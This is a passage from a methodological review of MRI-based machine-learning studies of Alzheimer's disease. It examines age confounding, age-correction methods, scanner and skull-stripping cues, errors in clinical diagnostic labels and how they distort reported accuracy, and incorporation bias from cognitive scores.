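where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SD the standard deviation. The OASIS-3 sample in *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* contains 167 patients (mean age 73.8, SD 6.0) and 865 controls (mean age 68.2, SD 7.8). The difference of 5.6 years divided by 9.9 is 0.57, and Φ(0.57) is about 0.71. A model that reached an AUC of 0.75 on raw scans from this sample would have added little to the participants' dates of birth.

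The baseline shows how much age could contribute, but not how much a particular model relies on age. To find out, researchers can compare the ages of the people the model misclassifies, report accuracy for each age band, and check whether the model's output rises with age among controls alone.

### Studies with younger controls

Hon and Khan built a dataset from OASIS-1 that other researchers have reused. They randomly picked 100 people with dementia and 100 without. OASIS-1 has only 98 people without dementia aged 60 or over, so at least two of the 100 controls must be younger. If they drew the controls from all 316 people without dementia, about 69 would be under 60, and labelling everyone aged 60 or over as a patient would be about 84.5% accurate.

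Tufail, Ma and Zhang (2018), in *Binary Classification of Alzheimer's Disease using sMRI Imaging modality and Deep Learning*, trained three networks on this dataset and reached 94% to 99% accuracy. They then trained the same three networks on 90 patients and 90 controls from OASIS-1, with a mean age of 77 in both groups, and accuracy fell to between 61% and 65%.

Young controls may account for part of that gap of about 30 points, but Tufail and colleagues suspect another cause. Hon and Khan probably put slices from the same person in both the training and the validation data, so the networks could recognise individuals. The two sets also differed in which slices they used. Isolating the effect of age would require changing only the ages, and this experiment changed several things at once.

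Varzandian, Razo and colleagues (2021), in *Classification-Biased Apparent Brain Age for the Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease*, combined 1,668 people from ADNI and AIBL with 233 healthy people from IXI, a public collection of brain scans. They used only IXI subjects aged 55 or over to make the age ranges similar. Their separate models for men and women had reported accuracies of 88% and 92%. Answering "control" every time would score 71% for men and 79% for women.

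Despite the age limit, the IXI controls had a mean age of 65, compared with 74 to 76 for the patients. Including the IXI controls roughly doubled the gap between the average patient and the average control, from about 1.5 to 2.9 years. Age alone still separates patients from controls with an AUC of only about 0.60 for each sex, so it can explain little of the reported accuracy. A larger concern is that none of the patients came from IXI. Anything that identifies a scan as coming from IXI, such as its contrast, also identifies the person as a control.

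### Age limits and matching

The simplest remedy is an age limit. Jha, Kim and Kwon (2017), in *Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease Using Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Transform*, excluded everyone under 60 from OASIS-1 and anyone with incomplete records. This left 28 patients and 98 controls. They reported 90% accuracy, while answering "control" every time would give 78%. A limit of 60 works well in OASIS-1, since the remaining controls have a mean age of 75.9 and most patients are in groups averaging 76 to 77, but it removes more than half of the dataset. The IXI example shows that a limit can also leave a large age gap, so researchers should check the ages again after applying it.

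Matching by age is stricter. *An MRI-Derived Definition of MCI-to-AD Conversion for Long-Term, Automatic Prognosis* paired every training subject in one class with someone in the other class whose age differed by at most a year. Matching excludes people who have no partner. Even matching the older people in OASIS-1 only by ten-year age band would give 85 pairs and leave out 15 patients and 13 controls.

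Patients and controls can have the same mean age without being matched on age. If the patients were all 75 and half of the controls were 65 and half 85, both groups would average 75, but a rule based on age would separate them perfectly. A paper should therefore report the spread of ages as well as the means, or show the two distributions.

Matching also removes some legitimate information, because dementia becomes more common with age and a doctor reading a scan knows how old the patient is. Accuracy in an age-matched sample measures what the scan adds to that knowledge, which is usually what readers want to know about a diagnostic model. It does not estimate how often the model would be right in a clinic where patients vary in age. Some studies include younger adults without symptoms to detect the disease early, but those people are the target of the test and cannot also serve as its healthy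 controls.

### Removing the effect of healthy ageing

Matching leaves a different problem unsolved. A 62-year-old patient may have lost less tissue in total than a healthy 85-year-old, and a model that ignores age will tend to misclassify both. Dukart and colleagues proposed correcting each measurement for age before training. The method has three steps:

1. For each voxel or brain region, fit a straight line through the controls' measurements against their ages. The slope *b* is the average change per year in healthy people.
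2. Subtract the part that age explains from everyone's measurements, patients included: adjusted value = measured value − *b* × (age − reference age).
3. Train the classifier on the adjusted values.

Any reference age will do, because changing it shifts all values by the same amount. Suppose a region shrinks by 0.05 millilitres a year in controls and has an average volume of 5.25 millilitres at 75.

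| | Age | Measured volume (ml) | Adjusted to age 75 (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 62 | 5.30 | 4.65 |
| Healthy person | 85 | 4.80 | 5.30 |

Before the correction, the healthy person looks sicker than the patient. Afterwards, the patient is 0.60 millilitres below normal and the healthy person is slightly above normal.

Dukart and colleagues fitted the line only to controls because the effects of age and disease are hard to separate in patients. Compared with healthy people of the same age, younger patients in their sample had lost more tissue than older patients had. A line fitted to patients would therefore include some of the disease's effect, and correcting for age would remove it.

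Another approach is to give the model age as an additional input. For a linear classifier, this is closely related to correcting the measurement for age, because a score of *w* × (measurement − *b* × age) gives the measurement a weight of *w* and age a weight of −*wb*. *An MRI-Derived Definition* calls the two approaches essentially equivalent for a linear support vector machine. However, they differ in a way that matters when the groups are not matched for age. Healthy ageing determines the weight on age in the correction, whereas training can choose any weight when age is an input, including one that exploits the age gap between patients and controls.

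Falahati, Ferreira and colleagues (2015) compared the two approaches in *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer's Disease*, using data on 1,082 people from ADNI and AddNeuroMed, a European cohort. They trained a linear model on 55 brain measurements to separate people with AD from controls, then used it to predict which people with MCI would progress. The table gives their accuracies alongside those of Dukart and colleagues.

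| Study and task | People | No correction | Age as an input | Age trend removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dukart and colleagues: AD or control | 159 | 81.9% | – | 83.2% |
| Falahati and colleagues: AD or control | 637 | 86.7% | 87.3% | 88.2% |
| Falahati and colleagues: MCI, progression in 12 months | 445 | 62.7% | 62.9% | 65.0% |
| Falahati and colleagues: MCI, progression in 36 months (ADNI only) | 322 | 66.8% | 69.3% | 70.8% |

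The gains are small. In the first row, the 1.3-point gain is equivalent to two people, although it is an average over 60 random divisions of the data. In the second row, the correction produced a net gain of ten correct labels. But the pattern of errors changed as expected. Without correction, the controls whom Falahati and colleagues' model misclassified had a mean age of 79, and the misclassified patients had a mean age of 73. After either correction, the ages of the two groups no longer differed significantly.

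In both studies the patients and controls had almost the same mean age, so age added noise and correcting for it raised accuracy. In a sample with young controls and old patients, age helps the model tell the groups apart, so the same correction should lower accuracy. The size of the drop would be a rough measure of how much age had contributed.

The correction requires controls across the patients' whole age range, because a line fitted to 25-year-olds is a poor guide to healthy 85-year-olds. It also assumes that the change with age is a straight line, whereas Marcus and colleagues found that the loss of brain volume accelerates in old age. Falahati and colleagues noticed that some measurements, such as hippocampal volume, sloped slightly the other way in patients after the correction, which suggests that it may overcorrect in the oldest. Researchers must also fit the line on training data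 only. Dukart and colleagues repeated their analysis this way and still found a gain, from 82.4% to 84.3%.

*The influence of sample size* examines how many controls such a correction needs. The researchers used a more elaborate version called a normative model. It estimates the normal range of each brain measurement for a person's age and sex, then measures how far the person's value deviates from it. They fitted the model on between 5 and 692 OASIS-3 controls and varied the mix of ages. Stable estimates required about 200 controls, or about 50 if they first fitted the model on 42,747 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. When younger people were over-represented among the controls, the model exaggerated how abnormal older people's brains were, especially in patients.

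Yet the AUC for separating patients from controls was about 0.86 with as few as 15 controls, whichever age groups dominated. A poor reference group can therefore distort an individual's result, such as the list of regions that look abnormal, without lowering the reported accuracy.

Researchers can apply the same correction to whole images. *Convolutional Neural Networks-Based MRI Image Analysis for the Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* fitted a line for every voxel in scans of healthy people, then adjusted all the images before training a neural network.

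### Cues that remain after matching

A model may still use unintended cues when patients and controls have the same ages. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) matched 990 ADNI scans of 159 patients by age and sex to 990 scans of 201 controls, with mean ages of 75.3 and 75.1. They put all of a person's scans in either the training set or the test set. They trained the same small convolutional network on eight versions of the images, up to 30 times each.

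Four versions kept the whole head, and four had the skull removed (skull-stripping). In each set of four, one version kept the normal shades of grey. In the other three, the researchers turned every voxel black or white depending on whether its brightness exceeded a threshold, set as a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter. This removes the fine contrast between grey and white matter and leaves mainly shapes.

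| Image | Whole head | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal grey shades | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78% | 82% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by about 11 points. Removing the grey shades from the skull-stripped images lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, about the same as the variation between training runs. Maps of the voxels that most affected the network's output mostly highlighted the edge of the brain, where skull-stripping creates a sharp boundary that the original image doesn't have. Tinauer and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners.

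The experiment shows that the networks did not need the texture of brain tissue and that a preparation step affected what they learned. It is weaker evidence that the cue was false. A black-and-white outline still contains the size and shape of the brain and, at the higher thresholds, the fluid-filled ventricles, which enlarge as tissue is lost. A network that responds to these features is detecting real atrophy. But the stripping program might make different mistakes on patients' scans than on controls', such as cutting too deeply into a shrunken brain, and the network could learn those mistakes. Testing the network on the same scans stripped with a different program could help distinguish these explanations.

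Matching on age and sex can also leave differences between hospitals. Tinauer and colleagues list the sources of the 3,269 scans they had before matching. At one site, which used a GE scanner, 31 of 34 scans were of patients; at another, which used a Philips scanner, 8 of 92 were. If the matched sample retained such imbalances, a network could gain accuracy by recognising the scanner. Researchers can check for this as they would for age, by training a model on the site and scanner alone and reporting its accuracy next to the main model's.

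## Check how far the diagnoses can be trusted

Differences in age or scanner can help a model reproduce the diagnoses in a dataset for the wrong reasons. The diagnoses themselves may also be wrong, because clinicians sometimes mistake another disease for Alzheimer's disease or miss Alzheimer's altogether. Such errors in the data used to train or test a model are called label noise. Label noise usually lowers the reported accuracy, but can raise it if the model has learned to make the clinicians' mistakes.

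### Clinical diagnosis and autopsy

A pathologist can check a diagnosis after death by looking for plaques, which are deposits of amyloid between nerve cells, and for tangles of tau inside the cells. Pathologists usually grade the density of plaques from none to frequent and the spread of tangles from Braak stage I to VI. Many old people have some of both, so pathologists have to choose how much counts as Alzheimer's disease. The clinicians' error rate depends on that choice.

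In *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Beach, Monsell and colleagues compared the two kinds of diagnosis for 919 people with dementia, using NACC records from 2005 to 2010. Clinicians had diagnosed 526 of them with "probable AD", the category ADNI requires of its patients.

| Autopsy standard for Alzheimer's disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | "Probable AD" diagnoses confirmed |
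|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or frequent plaques, Braak III–VI | 70.9% | 70.8% | 83.3% |
| Frequent plaques, Braak V–VI | 76.6% | 59.5% | 62.2% |

Of the 526 people, 88 had too little Alzheimer's pathology to meet the looser standard. Among these 88, the main finding was frontotemporal dementia in 15, vascular disease in 10, and in 9 it was Lewy body disease, in which another protein, alpha-synuclein, accumulates. Clinicians also missed Alzheimer's disease in 107 of the 271 people they had diagnosed with some other dementia.

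Everyone in this comparison had dementia, so the specificity measures how well clinicians tell one dementia from another, not how often they mistake a healthy person for a patient, which is probably much rarer.

Newer studies give similar figures. *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia are more specific* (Trudel, Therriault and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,363 autopsies from NACC and found that 20.2% of people diagnosed with AD dementia did not have enough pathology. The share was 6.9% for early-onset symptoms and 23.8% for late-onset symptoms, because older people more often have other diseases that also damage memory. Label noise therefore depends on the age of the sample. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases* (Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 75% of AD diagnoses made in routine hospital practice in Munich.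 When a patient had received several diagnoses, the study counted the correct one, which raises the figure. *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* reports a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 47% among 287 people with dementia.

ADNI's strict entry criteria did not prevent misdiagnosis. In *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Neuropathology Core*, Perrin, Franklin and colleagues (2024) examined the first 100 ADNI participants to be autopsied. Of the 91 with a clinical diagnosis of AD dementia, 19 (21%) had little or no Alzheimer's pathology. Perrin and colleagues call the remaining 79% the specificity, but it is the positive predictive value. Many correct diagnoses were also incomplete, since 60% of the people with clear Alzheimer's pathology had another condition that can cause dementia.

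Brain donors are not typical patients, and most autopsy studies use the last diagnosis before death, when symptoms are usually obvious. Machine-learning studies use earlier diagnoses. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* reports diagnoses and pathology by CDR level for 1,920 people. At a CDR of 0.5, 498 of the 621 people diagnosed with AD alone (80%) had Alzheimer's pathology, with or without Lewy bodies. This rose to 88% at a CDR of 1 and 92% at a CDR of 2. Clinicians also missed more cases early on, diagnosing neither Alzheimer's nor Lewy body disease in 35% of people with Alzheimer's pathology at a CDR of 0.5, compared with 8% at a CDR of 1. About half of ADNI's AD patients and 70% of those in OASIS-1 have a CDR of 0.5, so their labels are probably less reliable than studies of advanced dementia suggest.

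### Amyloid tests in diagnosed patients

Amyloid PET and spinal-fluid tests can check a diagnosis during life. In *Amyloid negativity in patients with clinically diagnosed Alzheimer disease and MCI*, Landau, Horng and colleagues (2016) found negative amyloid scans in 27 of 177 ADNI patients diagnosed with AD (15%) and 74 of 217 people with late MCI (34%).

Some of these scans may have been wrong. Of the 19 amyloid-negative AD patients who also had a spinal-fluid test, 14 were negative on that test too. If the fluid test were right in every disagreement, the share of AD patients without amyloid would fall from 15% to about 11%.

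The amyloid-negative patients also differed from the others in ways that suggest another disease. Only 4% carried ApoE ε4, compared with 75% of the amyloid-positive patients, and their MMSE scores fell about a third as fast. But both groups started with an average MMSE score of 22.6 and had similar hippocampal volumes. A model given only those two measurements would have little chance of telling the groups apart.

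The share can be higher in a clinic. *The value of FDG combined with PiB PET* describes a memory clinic where 68 of 94 patients diagnosed with AD (72%) had a positive scan. Following patients over time does not always correct the diagnosis either. Chételat, Ossenkoppele and colleagues (2016) followed amyloid-negative patients whose main symptom was memory loss and found that they usually continued to look like AD patients, and that in about half of these cases doctors never made another diagnosis.

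### Unstable diagnoses of MCI

MCI is a level of cognitive performance with many possible causes, so neither an autopsy nor an amyloid scan can confirm a diagnosis of MCI. The available checks are broader testing and follow-up.

Giving people several tests produces some false positives by chance. Researchers often count a person as impaired if at least one test score is 1.5 standard deviations or more below the norm. A healthy person has a 7% chance of scoring that low on one test, but a 34% chance of doing so at least once in six independent tests (1 − 0.933⁶). Real test scores correlate with one another, so the actual chance is lower than 34%.

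ADNI avoids that problem by using a single memory test, but then one bad day can decide the label. Suppose a graduate recalls ten story details on average, with a standard deviation of two between occasions. That person will score 8 or less, within ADNI's range for MCI, on about 23% of occasions, and will usually score above 8 at the next visit. The record then looks like a recovery, although the person's memory has not changed.

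Edmonds, Delano-Wood and colleagues looked for such cases among 825 ADNI participants with MCI (*Susceptibility of the conventional criteria for MCI to false positive diagnostic errors*, 2015). They took six scores from language, attention and memory tests that ADNI had not used for the diagnosis, and adjusted them for age and education. They then used a clustering program to group people with similar patterns of scores.

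| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly memory impairment | 288 | 34.9% |
| Mainly difficulty naming things | 153 | 18.5% |
| Poor attention and planning, plus other deficits | 102 | 12.4% |
| Normal on all six scores | 282 | 34.2% |

The normal group recalled 7.1 words after a delay, compared with 7.9 for ADNI's controls, and its spinal-fluid markers did not differ from the controls'. Over an average of 23 months, 10.7% of the group progressed to dementia and 9.2% returned to normal. In the group with poor attention and planning, 55.6% progressed.

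Clustering programs always produce groups, but the same 282 people stayed together whether Edmonds and colleagues asked for three, four or five clusters. Calling all 282 diagnoses false positives would go too far, because 28 of these people developed dementia, on average 33 months after entering the study, and 38% of the group carried ApoE ε4, compared with 28% of the controls. The standard criteria seem to miss cases less often than they produce false positives. According to a UC San Diego press release on the researchers' later work, the criteria miss 7% of cases.

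Some researchers now change the labels. *Brainstem substructures and cognition in prodromal Alzheimer's disease* applied the same clustering to ADNI's MCI participants and moved the normal group into the controls, which left 814 controls and 542 people with MCI. Its results are not comparable with those of a study that keeps ADNI's labels. Rates of reversion to normal are also not comparable between studies, because the criteria for reversion remain controversial, as *Intrinsic Brain Activity Alterations in Patients With Mild Cognitive Impairment-to-Normal Reversion* notes.

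Uncertain MCI labels may explain some of the errors in three-way classification. Fung, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Alzheimer's Disease Brain MRI Classification*, tested a three-dimensional network on 657 scans of people who were not in the training data. It classified 345 of them correctly (53%). Of its 312 errors, 278 confused MCI with one of the other two groups and only 34 confused AD with controls. Fung and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the coarse labelling of borderline patients. But people with MCI also have brains intermediate between those of the other two groups, so the same pattern would appear even if every label were right.

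### Different labels for the same CDR score

A CDR of 0.5 always counts as AD in OASIS-1 but can count as MCI or AD in ADNI. For OASIS-3, *A machine learning approach for identifying anatomical biomarkers* (Ahmad, 2024) classified healthy people as having developed MCI if their CDR rose from 0 to 0.5. The same score can therefore mean AD in one study and MCI in another, even when both use OASIS data.

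The CDR also measures how impaired a person is, not the cause of the impairment. A rule based on the CDR alone labels someone with mild impairment from vascular disease or depression as an AD patient, unless the researchers have excluded such people.

These differences can lower a model's score on a new cohort even if it correctly applies the diagnostic criteria behind its training labels. Suppose 35 of the 70 OASIS-1 patients with a CDR of 0.5 would have had MCI by ADNI's criteria, and a model trained on ADNI's AD patients and controls classified 18 of those 35 as controls. Those 18 errors among OASIS-1's 100 patients would limit its sensitivity to at most 82%. This may be one reason accuracy drops when researchers test ADNI-trained models on OASIS.

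### How wrong labels change the measured accuracy

Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, the share of people whose real condition it identifies, and *e* the share of people with a wrong label. In a two-way task, the model's output matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, the first case has a probability of *a*(1 − *e*) and the second (1 − *a*)*e*. Therefore

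measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 95% of 1,000 people, but 100 of those people have wrong labels. The model matches 855 of the 900 correct labels and five of the 100 wrong ones, where it makes the same mistake by coincidence. It therefore matches 860 labels and scores 86%, although its true accuracy is 95%.

| True accuracy | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
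|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Label noise also makes models look closer in accuracy than they are. If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). With 10% of labels wrong, a 10-point advantage shrinks to 8 points.

Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy behind a measured accuracy *m*:

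*a* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

With *m* = 86% and *e* = 10%, this gives 95% again. With *m* = 99% and *e* = 10%, it gives 111%, which is impossible. Under the formula's assumptions, a model can't score above 1 − *e*, so a reported 99% implies that at most 1% of the labels are wrong. Chance is unlikely to explain a score so far above the limit. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect model has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of matching at least 99 of 100 test labels.

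A reported accuracy of 99% for AD against controls can still be correct, because the number of wrong labels depends on what the label is supposed to mean. An amyloid-negative patient does not have Alzheimer's disease but does have dementia. That patient's label is correct if the model's task is to separate people with dementia from healthy people, and a carefully selected sample may have very few wrong labels for that task. If the task is to detect Alzheimer's disease, autopsies and amyloid scans indicate that 15% to 20% of the patient labels are wrong, which is 7.5% to 10% of all labels in a balanced sample with perfectly labelled controls. A score of 99% on such a sample shows agreement with the clinicians and cannot mean that the model detects Alzheimer's disease 99% of the time. The agreement may come from clear-cut cases, shared errors or leaked test data.

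In *Identifying individuals with Alzheimer's disease-like brains based on structural imaging*, Li, Jang and colleagues (2021) reached 94% accuracy on 136 AD patients and 268 controls from ADNI. They suspected that inaccurate clinical labels prevented a higher score. If 15% of their patients had no amyloid, about 20 of the 404 labels would be wrong, and a perfect detector of the disease would score 95%. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since a model that was worse at detecting the disease could also score 94% if it shared some of the clinicians' errors.

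### When the model repeats the clinicians' mistakes

The assumption of independent errors is often unrealistic. Clinicians look for memory loss and a shrunken hippocampus, and models often receive the same information. To allow for shared errors, let *w* be the share of people whom the model gets wrong (1 − *a*) and *j* the share for whom both the model and the label are wrong. Then

measured accuracy = 1 − *e* − *w* + 2*j*

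If 10% of labels are wrong and the model is truly 90% accurate, the measured accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

| Relationship between the errors | Both wrong (*j*) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 0% | 80% |
| Independent | 1% | 82% |
| Half are shared | 5% | 90% |
| All are shared | 10% | 100% |

In the last row, the model has learned to reproduce the clinicians' diagnoses exactly, including the wrong ones. Scoring the model against clinical labels cannot distinguish it from one that is always right.

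There is good evidence that clinicians' errors follow a pattern a model could learn. Witherow, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-enhanced non-amnestic Alzheimer's disease diagnosis from MRI and clinical features*, studied people whose Alzheimer's disease had been confirmed by biomarkers or autopsy. In ADNI, the first clinical diagnosis was right for 134 of 144 patients with typical memory loss (93%), but for only 30 of 87 without it (34%). In NACC, the figures were 91% and 52%. Part of the gap in ADNI comes from its entry criteria, which require a low story-recall score for a diagnosis of Alzheimer's. Witherow and colleagues used the same kind of score to identify patients without typical memory loss. A model trained on these labels would learn that people with good memory scores do not have the disease, and researchers who tested it against the same labels would count its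 mistakes as correct answers.

Different models can also misclassify the same people. In the test by Rye and colleagues, one model misclassified 22 of the 74 people with stable MCI as progressive, and the other misclassified 20. If their errors had been independent, both models would have misclassified about six of the same people, but they both misclassified 18. Rye and colleagues consider it possible that some of the stable MCI diagnoses were wrong. The models may also have made the same errors only because they had the same inputs and training data. Biomarker results for those 18 people would help to distinguish these explanations.

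### Training on better labels

Researchers can reduce label noise by using only people whose diagnosis a biomarker confirms. Witherow and colleagues did this when they trained a random forest on cognitive tests and MRI measurements to separate atypical Alzheimer's disease from other causes of impairment. The model detected 77% of the atypical cases in ADNI and 69% in NACC, while clinicians detected 34% and 52%. The comparison favours the model because it only had to choose between two groups, whereas the clinicians were diagnosing patients of every kind.

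Cleaner labels do not always help. In an earlier study, Li and colleagues trained a classifier only on amyloid-positive patients and amyloid-negative controls. They concluded that ADNI's ordinary clinical diagnoses gave a better balance between sensitivity and specificity, and used those diagnoses in their 2021 study. Filtering by amyloid status also leaves fewer people to train on and may remove the borderline cases a model could learn most from.

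Another option is to keep all the labels and allow for errors during training. If a model gives someone a probability *p* of having AD, and a share *e* of labels is wrong at random, the probability that the person is labelled "AD" is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. Training compares this corrected probability with the label. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, so for someone labelled "control" it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. With *e* = 10%, the corrected penalty cannot exceed −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, so one mislabelled person has less influence on the weights.

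This method requires a good estimate of *e* and assumes that errors are random. It would do little about the patients without memory loss in ADNI, because two-thirds of their labels are wrong in the same direction. Bloch and Friedrich instead remove low-valued training subjects, which does not require an estimate of *e*. However, they value each subject by the effect on accuracy in a validation set that also has clinical labels, so their method can remove unusual labels but cannot detect a mistake that clinicians make consistently.

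Noise-tolerant training does not correct errors in the test labels. If researchers score the improved model against ordinary clinical diagnoses, it may even appear less accurate despite detecting the disease better. The test set therefore needs confirmed diagnoses before the training set does, and confirming them costs less because the test set is smaller.

### Cognitively normal people with amyloid

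Controls can have the biological signs of Alzheimer's disease without any symptoms. *Prevalence of preclinical Alzheimer disease* reports abnormal amyloid in 22.8% of 259 people aged 70 with a CDR of 0. A commentary, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Blood-Based Biomarker Panels*, cites work by Jansen and colleagues (2015) that found abnormal amyloid in about 30% of all cognitively normal people in PET studies and 40% of those aged 80. It also cites autopsies in which about 40% of cognitively normal people, with a mean age of 82 to 85, met the pathological criteria for Alzheimer's disease. Matching controls to patients by age removes one source of false accuracy, but it also brings in more controls with amyloid, which becomes more common with age.

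Specialists disagree about whether these people have Alzheimer's disease, and the disagreement predates the current criteria. In 2011, committees added biomarkers to the clinical criteria but still tied the diagnosis to impairment, except in their recommendations on "preclinical" disease (Knopman, 2020).

In 2024, a workgroup of the Alzheimer's Association defined the disease by its biology alone. An abnormal result on an accepted test, such as amyloid PET, is enough for a diagnosis, even without symptoms. The workgroup nevertheless advised against routinely testing people who have no symptoms. The International Working Group, another panel of dementia specialists, published recommendations the same year that require both symptoms and abnormal biomarkers. It describes most cognitively normal people with abnormal biomarkers as "at risk", but makes an exception for people almost certain to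 develop symptoms, such as carriers of certain rare mutations.

The Association's main reason is that the disease process begins many years before symptoms, and the autopsy studies confirm that symptoms are an unreliable guide to it. Doctors diagnose cancer before it causes symptoms, a comparison Beach and colleagues also drew when they considered a definition that would count any brain with plaques and tangles as diseased. The International Working Group replies that many people with these changes will never become ill, so a diagnosis could frighten them without helping them. The figures in the commentary support this concern. Among cognitively normal people in their seventies with both amyloid and tau, fewer than 20% developed dementia within five years and fewer than 50% within 14 years. Both sides accept that the biological changes raise the risk of dementia, but they disagree about whether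 a process that may never cause harm should count as a disease.

The number of people counted as affected also depends on the choice of biomarker. In the sample of 70-year-olds, 22.8% had abnormal amyloid, but only 2.3% had both abnormal amyloid and abnormal phosphorylated tau, the form that accumulates in tangles. Requiring both would reduce the count from about 59 people to six.

The next table applies each definition to a typical study. It assumes that 15 of 100 patients have no amyloid, that 23 of 100 controls have amyloid, and that an amyloid test is the only biomarker.

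| | Clinical diagnosis | International Working Group | Alzheimer's Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Alzheimer's disease | 100 | 85 | 108 |
| People without it | 100 | 115 | 92 |
| Accuracy of a model that matches every clinical diagnosis | 100% | 92.5% | 81% |

The model's output is the same in all three columns. A model that detected amyloid perfectly would score 81% against the clinical diagnoses, because the 23 controls with amyloid would count as false positives and the 15 patients without it as false negatives. A study that aims to detect the disease early should therefore test its controls for amyloid and report their results separately.

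### Detecting disease before symptoms

Li and colleagues tried to find Alzheimer's-like brains among adults with no diagnosis. They measured the thickness of 148 areas of the cortex and the volumes of 16 deeper regions, then removed the normal effect of age using data from the Human Connectome Project Aging study, which covers generally healthy people aged 36 to over 90. They trained a support vector machine to separate ADNI's AD patients from its controls, and it reached 94% accuracy. They gave more weight to the measurements that differed most between patients and controls, and appear to have calculated those weights from all 404 people before cross-validation. If so, the test data influenced training and the 94% is somewhat too high.

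They then applied the classifier to people with milder symptoms or none.

| Group | People | Classified as AD-like |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI, late MCI | 96 | 41 (43%) |
| ADNI, early MCI | 180 | 30 (17%) |
| Adults with no diagnosis | 136 | 12 (9%) |

In the late MCI group, people the classifier labeled AD-like had more amyloid and tau than the rest, which supports the classification. In the early MCI group, the AD-like people had lower glucose metabolism than the rest but did not clearly differ in amyloid or tau.

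The result for the adults with no diagnosis is much less certain. The 12 AD-like people took longer on a test of attention (52 seconds against 34) and recalled fewer words, so their scans were related to their cognition. But a classifier with a specificity of 94% would wrongly flag about eight of 136 healthy people, and 12 is not far above that. The Human Connectome Project had no amyloid or tau measurements for these adults, and Li and colleagues had no follow-up data, so nobody can say how many of the 12 had the disease. The 94% accuracy for diagnosed patients does not carry over to this group.

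Ahmad measured early detection more directly, by checking who later declined. The study used 97 ADNI controls who remained healthy and 24 who developed MCI within five years. The corresponding OASIS-3 groups, defined by the CDR rule, had 533 and 117 people. All the scans came from the first visit, when everyone was classed as healthy.

With equal numbers in both groups, the best model was 69% accurate on ADNI (AUC 0.78) and 67% accurate on OASIS-3 (AUC 0.72), compared with 50% for guessing. With the original group sizes, the best accuracy on ADNI rose to 83%, but predicting that nobody would decline would have been 80% accurate. The OASIS-3 result is probably more reliable, because the balanced ADNI samples contained only 48 people each and Ahmad had used ADNI data to choose the measurements and algorithms.

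Wrong labels may make the models look less accurate than they are. If a third of the later MCI diagnoses were false positives, as Edmonds and colleagues' clustering suggests for ADNI's MCI group, a sixth of the labels in a balanced sample would be wrong. A perfect model would then score 83%, and a measured 69% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 79%. This assumes the label errors are random. If the models picked up on whatever led clinicians to diagnose MCI too readily, their true accuracy could be below 69%.

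## Check whether the inputs were also used to make the diagnosis

Clinicians diagnose MCI and dementia largely from interviews and cognitive tests, and many studies give a model the same test scores. The model can then score well by reconstructing how the clinicians reached their decision. Epidemiologists call this incorporation bias, which occurs when the test being evaluated is also part of the reference standard, the diagnosis used to score it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that this bias inflates both sensitivity and specificity. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes how it arises in research on cognitive disorders, where a biomarker will look more accurate than it is if the expert panel can see its results while agreeing on the diagnosis.

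Suppose a test is right in 63 of 70 clear-cut cases and 18 of 30 doubtful ones, for a true accuracy of 81%. The clinicians diagnose the clear-cut cases correctly without the test but follow its result in the doubtful ones. The test's results then match all 30 doubtful diagnoses, including the 12 that are wrong, so its accuracy measured against these diagnoses is 93%.

### Rebuilding a diagnosis from two scores

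A model may hardly need to learn anything if its inputs include a score used to make the diagnosis. ADNI's entry criteria separate controls from AD patients by CDR, and only one of the 418 ADNI controls selected by Samper-González and colleagues scored above 0. If all 342 patients scored above 0, as the criteria require, the rule "a CDR above 0 means AD" would classify 759 of 760 people correctly, or 99.9%. In OASIS-1 the same rule is always right, because the dataset defines its patients as people with a CDR above 0.

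The MMSE gives a similar result less directly. ADNI's criteria allow scores of 20 to 26 for AD patients and 24 to 30 for controls, so the rule "26 or below means AD" correctly classifies every AD patient who met the criteria. It misclassifies only controls who score 24 to 26. If 5% of controls scored in that range, balanced accuracy would be 97.5%.

Combining the two scores also separates most people with MCI. The table applies ADNI's criteria to each combination.

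| CDR | MMSE | Diagnosis the criteria allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24–30 | Control |
| 0.5 | 27–30 | MCI |
| 0.5 | 24–26 | MCI or AD |
| 0.5 | 20–23 | AD |
| 1 | 20–26 | AD |

Suppose a sample has 100 people from each of the three groups, and 48 of the AD patients have a CDR of 0.5, as in ADNI. If half of those 48 score 24 to 26 on the MMSE, and the rule assigns MCI whenever the criteria allow both MCI and AD, it makes 24 errors in 300 people. Its three-way accuracy is 92%, without any information about the brain. A decision tree could find these cut-offs from a few hundred examples, because it splits people at whichever threshold best separates the labels.

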